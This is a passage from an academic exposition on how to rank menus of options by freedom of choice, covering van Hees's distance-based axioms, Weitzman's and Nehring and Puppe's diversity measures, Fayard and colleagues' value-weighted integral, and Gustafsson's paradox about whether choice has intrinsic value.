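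He keeps two of Pattanaik and Xu's axioms, no-choice indifference and strict monotonicity, and replaces only independence. In his version of independence, a new option counts for more the farther it is from the options already on the menu.

### The new axioms

Let D(A, x) be the distance between a menu A and an option x that is not on it. *Restricted independence* concerns two menus, A and B, that both gain x:

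- If A ∼ B, then A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x} if and only if D(A, x) ≥ D(B, x).
- If A ≻ B and D(A, x) ≥ D(B, x), then A ∪ {x} ≻ B ∪ {x}.

If A offers more freedom than B but x is farther from B than from A, the axiom leaves open whether adding x makes up for B's disadvantage.

When a menu has only one option, D is the distance between two options, so the axiom gives the right answer about the commuter. The menus {train} and {blue car} tie, and the red car is farther from the train than from the blue car, so {train, red car} ≻ {blue car, red car}.

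Van Hees also considers two related axioms. *Weak restricted composition* compares adding x with adding y to the same menu, and requires that A ∪ {x} ≽ A ∪ {y} if and only if D(A, x) ≥ D(A, y). *Restricted composition* covers the general case of adding x to A and y to B. It imposes the same two conditions as restricted independence, with D(B, y) in place of D(B, x). It is the strongest of the three axioms, but weaker than one Sen used in 1991.

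No-choice indifference, strict monotonicity and restricted independence again yield the cardinality ranking if every new option is equally far from every menu. Otherwise, we have to decide how to measure the distance from an option to a menu with several options.

Van Hees tries six definitions. Suppose that a person may express opinions at 0 and 20 on a political scale, and that the government is considering permitting one more, at −0.1, 10 or 29. The distances from {0, 20} are:

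| Definition of distance | −0.1 | 10 | 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest member | 0.1 | 10 | 9 |
| Farthest member | 20.1 | 10 | 29 |
| Mixture (¾ nearest, ¼ farthest) | 5.1 | 10 | 14 |
| Average | 10.1 | 10 | 19 |
| Sum | 20.2 | 20 | 38 |
| Nearest member plus sum | 20.3 | 30 | 47 |

In cases like this, van Hees finds it plausible that 10 is farther from the menu than −0.1 is, since −0.1 is almost the same opinion as 0. He also thinks one could argue that 29 is farther than 10, because 10 is only slightly farther from its nearest member, while 29 is much farther from the other one. Only two measures, the mixture and the nearest member plus the sum, agree with both judgements.

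### The nearest member

The most familiar definition is the distance to the nearest member, which is how we usually measure the distance from a house to the coast. Van Hees proves that this definition makes restricted independence incompatible with no-choice indifference if there are four equally spaced options. These could be holidays in Greece, labelled 1, 2, 3 and 4 by their length in weeks.

By no-choice indifference, {1} ∼ {4}. Suppose that we add 3 to both menus and then 2:

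- Option 3 is 2 away from option 1 but only 1 away from option 4, so {1, 3} ≻ {3, 4}.
- Option 2 is 1 away from the nearest member of each of these menus, so the ranking stays the same and {1, 2, 3} ≻ {2, 3, 4}.

Now suppose that we add 2 first and then 3:

- Option 2 is 2 away from option 4 but only 1 away from option 1, so {2, 4} ≻ {1, 2}.
- Option 3 is 1 away from the nearest member of each of these menus, so {2, 3, 4} ≻ {1, 2, 3}.

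The two orders rank the same two menus in opposite ways, so no ranking satisfies both axioms. The proof doesn't assume that the ranking is transitive or complete, so dropping either property would not remove the conflict.

Presumably {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} should tie, since each offers three consecutive lengths. The mistake arises when option 2 is added to {1, 3} and {3, 4}. Option 2 lies between the members of {1, 3}, close to both, but it widens the range of {3, 4}. Its distance to the nearest member is 1 in both cases, so the wider range doesn't affect the ranking. Since {1, 3} ranked above {3, 4}, {1, 2, 3} still ranks above {2, 3, 4}.

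The options don't have to be equally spaced. The same steps lead to a contradiction for options at 0, 10, 18 and 29, for example, because 10 and 18 are still each other's nearest neighbours.

Dropping no-choice indifference doesn't rescue the definition either. Van Hees shows that no transitive ranking satisfies weak restricted composition with nearest-member distances, again using the options 1 to 4:

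- Options 2 and 3 are equally far from {1, 4}, so {1, 2, 4} ∼ {1, 3, 4}.
- Option 1 is farther than option 2 from {3, 4}, so {1, 3, 4} ≻ {2, 3, 4}.
- Options 1 and 3 are equally far from {2, 4}, so {1, 2, 4} ∼ {2, 3, 4}.

The first two comparisons imply that {1, 2, 4} ≻ {2, 3, 4}, which contradicts the third.

Both results depend on how the options are arranged. Nehring and Puppe explain that Martin Weitzman considered measuring a menu's diversity by adding its options one at a time and summing each new option's distance to the nearest one already there. For the options 1, 2 and 3, this gives 1 + 1 = 2 if we add them in that order, but 2 + 1 = 3 if we add 2 last. Weitzman showed that the total is the same in every order if and only if the distances are *ultrametric*, meaning that among any three options, the two largest distances are equal.

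The commuter's options can satisfy this condition. If the train is 20 away from each car and the cars are 1 apart, the total is 21 whatever order the options are added in. Ranking menus by this total satisfies restricted independence, so nearest-member distance works well for the example that started the debate. Distances in an evolutionary tree can also be ultrametric. But the distances between three different points on a line never are, because the outer two points are farther apart than either is from the middle one. The condition therefore fails for any three options that differ only in length, only in price or only in political position.

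### The farthest member and the mixture

Measuring distance to the farthest member leads to the same kind of conflict between no-choice indifference and restricted independence. No-choice indifference gives {2} ∼ {3}. Option 1 is farther from 3 than from 2, so adding it gives {1, 3} ≻ {1, 2}. In both of these menus, the member farthest from option 4 is option 1, at distance 3, so adding option 4 preserves the ranking and gives {1, 3, 4} ≻ {1, 2, 4}.

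If we add 4 first, then {2, 4} ≻ {3, 4}, because 4 is farther from 2 than from 3. Option 1 is 3 away from the farthest member of each menu, so adding it gives {1, 2, 4} ≻ {1, 3, 4}. This again contradicts the ranking we get by adding 1 first. According to van Hees, the fault is the same as before, because D depends on only one member of the menu.

A mixture of the two distances uses more information, and the proof with four options does not apply to it. Option 2 is equally far from the nearest members of {1, 3} and {3, 4}, but it is farther from option 4 than from option 1. The mixture therefore places option 2 farther from {3, 4} than from {1, 3}, so restricted independence does not determine how the two menus rank once option 2 is added to both.

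However, the mixture conflicts with no-choice indifference and restricted composition if there are five equally spaced options. Van Hees starts from {1} ∼ {2} and adds 4 to the first menu and 5 to the second. Each new option is 3 away, so {1, 4} ∼ {2, 5}. The first menu then gains 2 and 5, while the second gains 3 and 1, and the order matters:

- Suppose that the first menu gains 2 and the second gains 3. Each new option is 1 away from the nearest member and 2 away from the farthest, so {1, 2, 4} ∼ {2, 3, 5}. Next, the first gains 5 and the second gains 1. The distances are now 1 and 4 in both cases, so {1, 2, 4, 5} ∼ {1, 2, 3, 5}.
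- Suppose instead that the first menu gains 5 and the second gains 1. The distances are 1 and 4 in both cases, so {1, 4, 5} ∼ {1, 2, 5}. Next, the first gains 2 and the second gains 3. Both are 1 away from the nearest member, but 2 is 3 away from the farthest and 3 is only 2 away, so {1, 2, 4, 5} ≻ {1, 2, 3, 5}.

This holds for any mixture that gives both distances some weight. The result is slightly weaker than the previous ones because it needs the stronger axiom, restricted composition. Someone who likes the mixture could reject that axiom and try to keep restricted independence.

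### Using every distance

These failures suggest that D should depend on all the members of the menu. Van Hees considers three such definitions: the average distance to the members, the sum of those distances, and the distance to the nearest member plus that sum. He takes them from philosophers of science who study how close a theory is to the truth. These philosophers treat the theory as a set of statements and the truth as a single statement, so they also need a distance between a set and a point.

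Ranking menus by the total distance between all pairs of their options satisfies all the axioms so far, including no-choice indifference, strict and strong monotonicity, and the three new axioms. Adding an option increases the total by the sum of its distances to the existing members. The order of adding options doesn't matter, because each pair counts once whichever of its members comes first. The menus {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} both have a total of 4, so they tie.

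There is therefore no general conflict between graded dissimilarity and these six axioms. But van Hees doesn't find the ranking convincing, because it gives too much credit to near-copies. In the example about opinions, permitting −0.1 adds 20.2 to the total, while permitting 10 adds only 20. The near-copy adds more however close it is to 0, as long as it lies on the side away from 20. Most of its score comes from its distance to 20, which the opinion at 0 already provided.

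The total also jumps when two options merge. It is 40.2 for {−0.1, 0, 20} and stays above 40 as the option at −0.1 moves towards 0, but it drops to 20 when the two become identical. Nehring and Puppe reject a measure based on average dissimilarity because of such jumps, and think other measures based on sums have similar problems.

One of the main objections to counting options was that it rewards near-copies, and summing the distances between options has the same problem. Suppose a train is 20 away from each of ten cars in slightly different shades of grey. The distances within this menu add up to more than 200, while those among four options that are all 20 away from each other add up to only 120.

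Averaging the distances doesn't solve this problem. The point −0.1 has an average distance of 10.1 from the members of {0, 20}, while the point 10 has an average distance of 10, so the near-copy still scores higher. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, find the same fault in the average distance between all pairs, a common measure of how varied a computer system's images or recommendations are. They place 16 points in a unit square. The average is highest, at 0.91, when each corner holds four identical points, while a visibly more varied arrangement scores only 0.71.

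### Insensitivity to small differences

Van Hees turns the complaint about near-copies into a further axiom, *insensitivity to small differences*. It requires two positive thresholds, one larger than the other, that are the same for every menu. If option x is at most the smaller threshold away from some option on the menu, and option y is at least the larger threshold away from every option on it, then adding y must give at least as much freedom as adding x.

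This requirement is modest. Near-copies can still add something, and the two additions can even tie. It doesn't apply to options that are neither very close to the menu nor clearly apart from it.

Even so, it conflicts with weak restricted composition if D is the sum or the average. Let the thresholds be 1 and 5, and let the menu be {0, 20}. Option 10 is 10 away from both members, while −0.1 is 0.1 away from 0, so the new axiom requires {0, 10, 20} ≽ {−0.1, 0, 20}. But −0.1 has the larger total and average distance from the members, so weak restricted composition requires {−0.1, 0, 20} ≻ {0, 10, 20}.

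The proof uses no other axioms and doesn't assume transitivity. Weak restricted composition makes every difference in D count, however small. Here the two sums differ by only 0.2, which is enough to put the near-copy strictly ahead.

If options can be any points on a line, changing the thresholds doesn't remove the contradiction, since we can always choose a menu and two new options that fit them. If the list of options is finite, we can avoid the contradiction by setting the small threshold below the distance between any two options. But then no option counts as a near-copy of another, so the axiom never applies, even to cars in slightly different shades.

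Van Hees's last definition penalizes near-copies by adding an option's distance from the nearest member of the menu to the sum of its distances from all members. This gives the right answer for {0, 20}, where −0.1 scores 20.3 and 10 scores 30, but the wrong one for {0, 10, 30, 40}. There, option 20 is 10 away from its nearest member and its distances sum to 60, so it scores 70. Option −0.1 is 0.1 away from its nearest member and its distances sum to 80.4, so it scores 80.5.

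The definition fails because the sum of distances grows with the menu, while the distance to the nearest member doesn't. The near-copy has the larger sum because it is at the edge, far from most members, while option 20 is in the middle. As the menu gets longer, this difference eventually outweighs any fixed penalty for being a near-copy. Giving the nearest member ten times as much weight as the sum would fix the example, but the near-copy again scores higher than the middle option if the menu contains every multiple of 10 from 0 to 80 except 40. Van Hees's general proof uses this pattern, with longer menus for larger weights.

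### Distances between the existing options

All six definitions calculate D(A, x) only from the distances between x and the members of A, although the distances between the members can also affect how much x adds. For example, an option at 10 is 2 away from both members of {8, 12}, and 2 and 2.1 away from the members of {12, 12.1}. These distances are almost the same, but the option falls between the two members of the first set and is a clear alternative to the two near-copies in the second.

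Mironov and Prokhorenkova prove a result that covers many more formulas of this kind. They study numerical measures for collections of a fixed size, which may contain duplicates, and propose three axioms:

- *Monotonicity*: increasing any of the distances increases diversity.
- *Uniqueness*: replacing an object that has no duplicate with a copy of another object reduces diversity.
- *Continuity*: small changes in the distances do not make diversity jump.

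No measure satisfies all three if it is the sum of a part that depends only on one object's distances to the others and a part that depends only on the distances among those others. Uniqueness and continuity together imply that it can't matter which object in a collection has a duplicate. The sum of distances violates this. Adding a copy of 0 to {0, 10, 20} increases the total by 30, while adding a copy of 10 increases it by 20.

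This explains quite well why van Hees's simple formulas fail, but it does not settle his question. He compares menus of different sizes without duplicates, and a ranking of menus need not come from a continuous measure. His axioms also leave the definition of D open, so the failure of six definitions does not show that every definition fails.

The three new axioms hold for any numerical measure of menus that gives all single options the same value, provided D(A, x) is defined as the amount by which adding x to A increases the measure. The menu's new value is then its old value plus D, which is all that restricted independence and the two composition axioms require. The sum of distances is one such measure, but there are better ones.

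Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Kernel Diversity*, propose a measure for points in space that satisfies Mironov and Prokhorenkova's three axioms. For points on a line, it equals 1 plus the sum of g/√(g² + 4σ²) over the gaps g between neighbouring points, where σ sets the scale. If σ is 5, adding 10 to {0, 20} increases the measure by about 0.52, while adding −0.1 increases it by only about 0.01. If the measure also defines how dissimilar two options are, the resulting ranking of menus on a line satisfies all seven of van Hees's axioms, including insensitivity to small differences.

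The drawback is that we need the measure to define D, so D no longer helps us find the measure. Van Hees hoped to get from distances between options to a freedom ranking through a few plausible axioms, but defining D this way requires an independent argument for the measure. The thesis *Measures of Freedom of Choice* tries to provide one with a longer list of ten conditions, including no-choice and strict monotonicity conditions and conditions on the spread and evenness of the options. It finds that, given one additional assumption, only one class of measures satisfies all ten.

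Another response is to keep the nearest-member distance and weaken independence further. In *The Measurement of Diversity*, Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2001) apply their independence axiom only if each new option is the closest-lying member of its enlarged menu and the two new options are equally far from the menus they join. The closest-lying member is the one whose nearest neighbour is closest. If several members tie, we compare the distances to their second-nearest neighbours, and so on.

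This blocks the proof with four options. The axiom doesn't apply when 2 joins {3, 4}, because the member of {2, 3, 4} closest to the others is 3. It does apply when 2 joins {1, 3} and when 3 joins {2, 4}. The menus {1, 3} and {2, 4} tie, and each new option is 1 away from its nearest neighbour, so {1, 2, 3} ∼ {2, 3, 4}.

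## Valuing attributes, and joining variety to value

Bossert and colleagues' narrower independence axiom avoids the contradiction that van Hees found in nearest-member distance. Combined with two more axioms, it leads to a formula for ranking menus that is closely related to one by Weitzman. Weitzman's simpler idea, adding up nearest-member distances, had given different totals depending on the order in which the options were taken.

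### Weitzman's recursion

In his general formula, Weitzman (1991), in *On Diversity*, in effect uses whichever order gives the highest total. A menu with one option scores 0. The score of a larger menu is

V(A) = max_{x ∈ A} [V(A∖{x}) + d(x, A∖{x})],

where d(x, A∖{x}) is the distance from x to the nearest other option on the menu.

If we leave 10 out of the permitted opinions {0, 10, 20}, the other two score 20. Adding the distance from 10 to the nearest of them, which is 10, gives 30. Leaving out 0 or 20 instead gives 10 + 10 = 20, so the menu scores the larger total, 30.

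For {−0.1, 0, 20}, leaving out 0 gives the highest total. The other two opinions together score 20.1, and 0 is 0.1 away from the nearest of them, so the menu scores 20.2. Adding the centrist opinion to {0, 20} therefore raises the score by 10, while adding the near-copy raises it by only 0.2.

The formula also reverses the ranking that came from summing all the distances, which put the ten grey cars and the train ahead of four options that are all 20 apart. If the cars are 0.1 apart and the train is 20 away from each, those eleven options score 20.9, while the four score 60.

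Bossert and colleagues calculate their own score by elimination. They remove the closest-lying option, record its distance to its nearest neighbour, repeat this until one option is left, and add up the distances. Their theorem assumes that options exist at all the distances the proof needs. The elimination score then gives the only complete and transitive ranking that satisfies three axioms:

- *Simple monotonicity*: menus with at most two options rank by the distance between their options, which is zero if there is only one.
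- *Independence*, in the narrower form described above.
- *Link indifference*: suppose that u is no farther from z or from w than they are from each other. Then {z, w, u} ties with any pair whose distance is d(z, w) plus the distance from u to the nearer of z and w.

Link indifference makes a menu of three options tie with a pair. For example, {0, 10, 20} ties with two opinions that are 30 apart. Independence extends this to larger menus, which can then be compared by applying simple monotonicity to the resulting pairs.

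The weak point is link indifference, which more or less assumes that distances should be added. It provides no argument against the view that {0, 10, 20} should tie with a pair 25 apart.

Bossert and colleagues state that the elimination score always equals Weitzman's V, but this isn't quite right. For {0, 5, 10, 15, 20}, elimination removes 10 first and gives 5 + 5 + 5 + 20 = 35. Weitzman's formula starts with 0 and 20, then adds 10, 5 and 15, which gives 20 + 10 + 5 + 5 = 40. So, strictly speaking, the axioms characterize the elimination score. That score has its own drawback, because {0, 5, 10, 20} also scores 35, so permitting the opinion at 15 would add nothing.

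V always increases when a menu gains an option, but Nehring and Puppe object that an option can add more to a large menu than to a small one. Counting groups also had this fault. With the same opinions as before, adding 10 to {5, 15} raises V by 5, from 10 to 15, while adding it to {0, 5, 15, 20} raises V by 10, from 30 to 40.

### Adding up attributes

Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, start from what options have in common instead of how far apart they are. An *attribute* is a feature that some options share, such as being a car, and formally it is the set of options that have the feature. Each attribute F has a weight λ_F, which cannot be negative. The value of a menu is the total weight of all attributes that at least one of its options has:

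v(A) = Σ λ_F, summing over every attribute F with F ∩ A ≠ ∅.

Each attribute counts only once, however many options have it. Suppose that running on rails has a weight of 5, being a car has a weight of 4, and being blue and being red have a weight of 1 each. Then:

| Menu | Attributes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| {train} | rails | 5 |
| {blue car} | car, blue | 5 |
| {red car} | car, red | 5 |
| {blue car, red car} | car, blue, red | 6 |
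| {train, red car} | rails, car, red | 10 |
| {train, blue car, red car} | rails, car, blue, red | 11 |

The commuter loses 5 if the train line closes and 1 if somebody takes away the red car. No-choice indifference and strict monotonicity hold in this example, but Pattanaik and Xu's independence axiom fails because the red car adds 5 to {train} and only 1 to {blue car}.

An option adds to a menu the total weight of its attributes that no option already in the menu has. Enlarging a menu never removes attributes, so an option never adds more to a menu than to a smaller menu inside it. Weitzman's formula lacks this property.

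The dissimilarity of x from y is the total weight of the attributes that x has and y lacks. Here the red car is 1 away from the blue car and 5 away from the train. Dissimilarity is symmetric, meaning that x is always as far from y as y is from x, exactly when all single options have the same value. No-choice indifference therefore corresponds to the usual assumption that distance is symmetric.

If single options differ in value, the formula can also explain a remark by Thomas Aquinas, which Nehring and Puppe quote and Bervoets and Gravel repeat. Aquinas says that an angel is worth more than a stone, but that it doesn't follow that two angels are worth more than an angel and a stone. Suppose that being an angel has a weight of 9, each angel also has a unique attribute with a weight of 1, and a stone is worth 3. One angel is then worth 10, two angels 11, and an angel and a stone 13. If we weighted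 each option separately, as Klemisch-Ahlert did, two angels would always be worth more than an angel and a stone.

The formula covers very different rankings. If each option has one attribute of its own and all the weights are equal, it ranks menus by their number of options. Nehring and Puppe (2003), in *Diversity and dissimilarity in lines and hierarchies*, note that if the attributes are nested, like "at least adequate", "at least good" and "excellent", only the best option counts. They also mention that the weights can represent option value, as when an attribute is something the person might come to want.

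### When pairwise comparisons are enough

With n options, there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible attributes but at most n(n − 1) nonzero dissimilarities. For ten options, that is 1,023 attributes and 90 dissimilarities. Working only with dissimilarities would be much easier, but this isn't always possible.

Suppose two theorists assess a train, a bus and a car. The first gives each option an attribute of its own with a weight of 3, and gives a weight of 1 to each of three shared attributes: using the road (bus and car), running to a timetable (train and bus) and being fast (train and car). The second gives each option an attribute of its own with a weight of 4, and gives a weight of 1 to having a motor, which all three share. Both value every single option at 5 and every pair at 9, so they agree on the dissimilarity between any two options. But the first theorist values the full menu at 12, and the second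 values it at 13.

The trouble arises because the first theorist's attributes form a cycle. A cycle is three or more options arranged in a circle so that each pair of neighbours shares an attribute that no other option in the circle has. Nehring and Puppe prove that if there are no cycles, the values of single options and the dissimilarities between them determine the value of every menu, and greater dissimilarity never reduces that value. The converse also holds under a mild regularity condition.

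In a *hierarchy*, any two attributes either share no options or one contains the other, so there are no cycles. Adding an option then increases a menu's value by exactly that option's dissimilarity from the nearest member of the menu. The attributes of the commuter's train and cars form a hierarchy, which is why nearest-member distance worked for them.

There are also no cycles if the options lie on a line and each attribute covers an unbroken stretch of it. The value of a menu is then the value of its first option plus the dissimilarities between neighbours. If these depend only on the size of the gap, they must be a concave function of it, so each extra unit of distance adds no more than the one before. With the square root, for example, the gaps in {0, 10, 20} add up to about 6.3 and those in {−0.1, 0, 20} to about 4.8. The measure by Ban, Roh and colleagues described above has this form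 for points on a line, so the attribute approach gives it some of the independent support it needed.

Nehring and Puppe think that lines and hierarchies are less natural for measuring opportunity than for measuring biodiversity. Opportunities usually differ in several ways at once, and then even identical distances can be misleading. We can turn one of their geometric examples into a choice between jobs with four yes-or-no features:

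| Job | Outdoors | Abroad | Part-time | In a team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | no | no | no | no |
| b | no | no | yes | yes |
| c | yes | no | yes | no |
| x | no | yes | yes | no |
| y | yes | no | no | yes |

Any two jobs in {a, b, c, x} differ in exactly two features, and so do any two in {a, b, c, y}. If dissimilarity is the number of features in which two jobs differ, every measure based only on dissimilarities ranks the two menus equally. But {a, b, c, x} offers a choice about each feature, while {a, b, c, y} contains no job abroad. Nehring and Puppe call the first menu unambiguously more diverse, and this seems right.

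### Who chooses the attributes?

The theory does not specify which attributes matter or how much. Treating attributes as sets of options helps a little, because two descriptions of the same set then count as one attribute. Nehring and Puppe also think that if two attributes matter, having both should be allowed to matter too, but that having one or the other is usually an artificial attribute. This rules out some strange lists of attributes, but it doesn't determine whether a car's colour deserves any weight.

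We can calculate the weights if we already know the value of every menu. In the commuter's case, the weight of being a car is v({train, red car}) + v({train, blue car}) − v({train, blue car, red car}) − v({train}), or 10 + 10 − 11 − 5 = 4. This helps us find out what somebody's judgements imply, but it doesn't help someone who wants the weights in order to find the values.

Bervoets and Gravel object that assigning weights to attributes, like assigning numerical distances, assumes more than we know, so they use only a ranking of pairs. Nehring and Puppe accept that their theory needs numbers and call this essential.

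The complaint is fair, but how much it matters depends on which menus are being compared. If all single options have equal value, {train, red car} ranks above {blue car, red car} whenever the attributes the two cars share have more total weight than those the train and the red car share. Ranking these two menus therefore requires only a judgement about which pair has more in common.

The values of longer menus are more sensitive to the choice of weights. With a weight of 1 for each colour, seven cars in different colours are worth 11 and outrank a train and a car, which are worth 10. If each colour had a weight of ½ and being a car 4½, the seven cars would be worth only 8. Someone who uses attribute weights should therefore check whether a conclusion still holds under reasonable changes in them.

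### Combining variety with value

An attribute can describe either how varied a menu's options are or how good they are, but the formula doesn't specify how to balance the two. Sen objected that three dreadful options can't offer as much freedom as three excellent ones. Fayard and colleagues propose a measure that combines how much the chooser values the options with how varied the options are.

Each option is a list of scores on dimensions of welfare, such as health and mobility, where higher is always better. The person's value function u assigns a number to every possible list. Let A^D be the region of all points that are no better than some option on menu A in any dimension. The measure is the integral

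Φ(A) = ∫_{A^D} φ(u(x)) dx.

We add up φ(u(x)) over every point in the region, so a menu scores highly if it reaches far in many directions and the points it covers are valuable. The *freedom-sensitivity function* φ determines how much the more valuable points count compared with the less valuable ones.

In their main example, an option's value is the sum of its two scores. Menu A contains only (10, 3), menu B contains the eight options (1, 8), (2, 7) and so on to (8, 1), and menu C contains (2, 10) and (5, 5).

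| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the best option | 13 | 9 | 12 |
| Φ with φ(t) = t² | 1,540 | 1,302 | 1,475.8 |
| Φ with φ(t) = t | 195 | 204 | 210 |
| Φ with φ(t) = √t | 74.0 | 84.0 | 83.6 |
| Φ with φ(t) = 1 | 30 | 36 | 35 |
| Lowest value out of reach | 3 | 8 | 5 |

The first and last rows are the two extremes between which Fayard and colleagues place their measure. The last row gives the lowest value at which some point lies just outside the region. A person at this extreme considers herself free to reach a level of welfare only if she can reach it in every possible way. (Fayard and colleagues print 7 for menu B, but every point outside its region is worth more than 8, and their later calculations use 8.)

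Squaring the values favours A, which has the best single option, while taking square roots favours B, which has the most even spread. When φ is constant, Φ is the area of the region. The measure therefore extends Xu's ranking by volume, but u can give some dimensions more weight than others, such as health over mobility.

The measure satisfies several conditions:

- An option that is no better than an existing one in any dimension adds nothing. This deals with Sen's example of permission to hop home for someone who can already walk.
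- An option increases the score if it brings a region of positive size within reach. Fayard and colleagues call this strong monotonicity, although it is weaker than the axiom of the same name above.
- Changing the units of a dimension doesn't affect the ranking, as long as we restate u in the new units.
- The score changes gradually when the region does.
- For any φ, the score lies between those of two reference menus based on the extremes. One contains every possible option as valuable as A's best, and the other every possible option at the lowest value out of A's reach.

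The bounds can be very wide. With φ(t) = t, they are about 171 and 243 for B but 9 and 772 for A.

### Gaertner and Xu's alternative

Fayard and colleagues know of only one earlier approach that combines variety with value, in several papers by Gaertner and Xu. It uses a reference point, such as a poverty line or the average level of development. In the adapted version that Fayard and colleagues discuss, a menu's score is negative if its region doesn't include this point, and reflects how far the region falls short of it. If the region includes the point, the score is the largest distance one can move from it, in every direction that makes no dimension worse, without leaving the region.

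They object that only the nearest part of the boundary affects the score. Suppose the reference point is (4, 4) and the menu is {(5, 5)}, which scores 1. Adding (10, 5) doubles what the person can achieve on the first dimension without loss on the second, but the score is still 1 because the second dimension can still rise by only 1. With φ(t) = t, Fayard and colleagues' measure rises from 125 to 375.

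This is a serious flaw in a general measure of freedom. It is less serious for Gaertner and Xu's original purpose of assessing human development, since someone concerned with deprivation may reasonably focus on the dimension where a person has the least freedom.

### What the integral leaves open

The integral has problems too. An option that scores 0 on any dimension adds nothing, however well it does on the others, because the region beneath it has no volume. The ranking also depends on where each scale starts. With φ constant, C beats A by 35 to 30. If the second scale starts three points lower, every second score rises by 3 and A wins by 60 to 50. Health and mobility have no obvious zero, so the choice of starting point is hard to avoid or justify.

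The role of φ is also less clear than it seems. Squaring the values with φ has the same effect as leaving φ(t) = t and using u² as the value function, and u² ranks single options exactly as u does. We can therefore separate a person's attitude to freedom from her valuation of the options only if u contains more information than a ranking of the options. Kreps's theorem had a similar problem with probabilities and utilities. Fayard and colleagues leave for later work how to determine a person's φ.

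They also leave open how to compute the measure efficiently. With two dimensions, the number of integrals grows linearly with the number of undominated options. With more dimensions, their exact method needs one integral for every non-empty set of undominated options, which is more than a million integrals when there are twenty of these options.

A menu with the single option (7, 7) scores higher than A, B and C under all four versions of φ in the table. Most of its score comes from points such as (3, 6), which the person can't choose. That may be acceptable in a measure of how good her menu is, but she has no choice, while someone with menu B can choose among eight options.

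## Whether choice and variety are valuable in themselves

Fayard and colleagues' measure can rank someone with one option above someone with eight. This is a fault only if having a choice is worth something apart from what the person gets from it. Gustafsson argues that it isn't, though he accepts that freedom of choice tends to help people get better outcomes.

If choice were valuable in itself, even someone who would buy insurance anyway would be better off choosing it from the menu {buy, skip} than being forced to buy it, other things being equal.

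### Gustafsson's paradox

In this section, A ≽ B means that the freedom of choice menu A offers is intrinsically at least as good as the freedom of choice B offers. Gustafsson thinks that this relation should satisfy five conditions if freedom of choice has intrinsic value:

- *Rational diversity*: if it is rational to prefer x to y and also rational to prefer y to x, then {x, y} ≻ {x}.
- *Dominated options*: adding options doesn't improve the freedom of choice if some option already on the menu is one that any rational person must prefer to all of them.
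- *Expansions*: adding options never makes the freedom of choice worse.
- *Parity*: no menu with a single option offers better freedom of choice than another menu with a single option.
- *Transitivity*, as before.

Parity is the counterpart of no-choice indifference for the value of freedom. Rational diversity is weaker than strict monotonicity because it applies only where rational people may disagree.

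The counterexample has three options: buying insurance, skipping it, and getting it for free. Rational people may differ about whether to buy, since buying costs money now and skipping leaves a risk. But everyone must prefer free insurance to both. Sugden has an example with the same structure, in which a dental operation can involve pain, side effects or neither.

The contradiction takes four steps:

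1. {buy, skip, free} ∼ {free}. Expansions implies that the larger menu is at least as good, and the condition about dominated options implies that it is no better.
2. {buy, skip, free} ≽ {buy, skip}, by expansions.
3. {buy, skip} ≻ {buy}, by rational diversity.
4. {free} ≻ {buy}, by transitivity. But parity rules this out.

Gustafsson would give up rational diversity. It is the only one of the five conditions that implies that some menu offers better freedom of choice than another, so the other four are all true if freedom of choice has no intrinsic value. He admits that the theorem alone doesn't show which condition is false. His argument fails if someone who believes in the intrinsic value of choice can plausibly reject one of the other four.

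### The older theorem

The case of walking and hopping showed that Jones and Sugden's three principles conflict even when there are only two options. Their own example is a prisoner whose cell is no longer locked at night, but whose guards will shoot him if he leaves. Their principle about significant options implies that {stay, get shot} offers better freedom of choice than {get shot}.

Gustafsson thinks a believer in intrinsic value could deny this. The prisoner gains a far better outcome, but a choice made under threat of death is not a good example of valuable freedom. Rational diversity avoids the problem because it doesn't apply when no rational person would prefer to be shot. The new paradox starts from a choice about which reasonable people disagree, the kind that liberals have most reason to value.

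Jones and Sugden also draw a different lesson from their theorem. They think a menu can be valuable because it can satisfy many reasonable preferences, or because it requires a significant act of choice. Each principle seems right on one of these interpretations of a menu's value, and we switch between them without noticing.

Gustafsson replies that the inconsistency returns once we consider the overall intrinsic value of freedom of choice, which takes every interpretation into account. This reply seems hasty. On the first interpretation, {free} should rank above {buy} because free insurance suits every reasonable person better, so the parity condition fails. On the second, adding free insurance to {buy, skip} makes a hard decision trivial, so the expansions condition fails. If neither kind of value satisfies all five conditions, it is unclear why their total should.

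### Which condition could a defender reject?

The philosopher Thomas Hurka would reject the condition about dominated options. He values agency, which for him includes being responsible for what one turns down. Someone who picks the best of ten options is responsible for turning down the other nine, and so has more agency in this sense than if the best had been the only option.

Gustafsson replies with the example of an employee whose employer lets her cut her own salary by any amount. She will ignore the offer, and it is hard to believe there is anything intrinsically good about having it.

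Rejecting this condition also commits us to more than the example suggests. Suppose we can measure the value of freedom of choice in numbers. Then {free} and {buy} have the same value by parity, and {buy, skip, free} has at least as much value as {buy, skip} by expansions. So adding buying and skipping to {free} must increase the value by at least as much as adding skipping to {buy}. This means that two options no sensible person would take must together add at least as much value as a real alternative does, so giving dominated options a little value isn't enough. Someone who thinks that the value of freedom increases with the number of options can accept this, but few others will want to.

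Gustafsson also has a general argument for the condition. Suppose we add to {free} two more free policies that differ from the first only in ways it would be irrational to care about. He thinks this adds nothing of value. Suppose we then replace one of the added policies with insurance that costs money (buy) and the other with no insurance (skip). Making options worse can't improve the freedom of choice, so {buy, skip, free} is no better than {free}.

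One could object that the replacement makes the menu more varied. Gustafsson responds with Nehring and Puppe's attributes. The relevant ones are safety and costing nothing, and free insurance already has both. But by this measure {buy} has only one of them, so {free} is more varied even though each menu has a single option. Anyone who values variety in this way therefore has a reason to reject parity.

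One could also reject expansions, as Pattanaik and Xu's simpler rule does, on the grounds that a choice is valuable only if rational people may differ about it. Gustafsson objects with a case where free insurance is only very slightly better than each person's favourite of the other two options, while people feel strongly about whether to buy or skip. If the choice between buying and skipping is very valuable, adding free insurance destroys that value for a tiny gain. It would then be better overall not to offer it, which he thinks is a strange thing for a liberal to say.

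However, this result doesn't depend on rejecting expansions. Suppose the choice between buying and skipping has an intrinsic value of 5, the better of the two is worth 10 to the person, and free insurance is worth 11. If we can add these values, {buy, skip} is worth 15. A menu with one option offers no choice, so {free} is worth 11. If dominated options add nothing, {buy, skip, free} is also worth 11, so the person is better off without the offer of free insurance.

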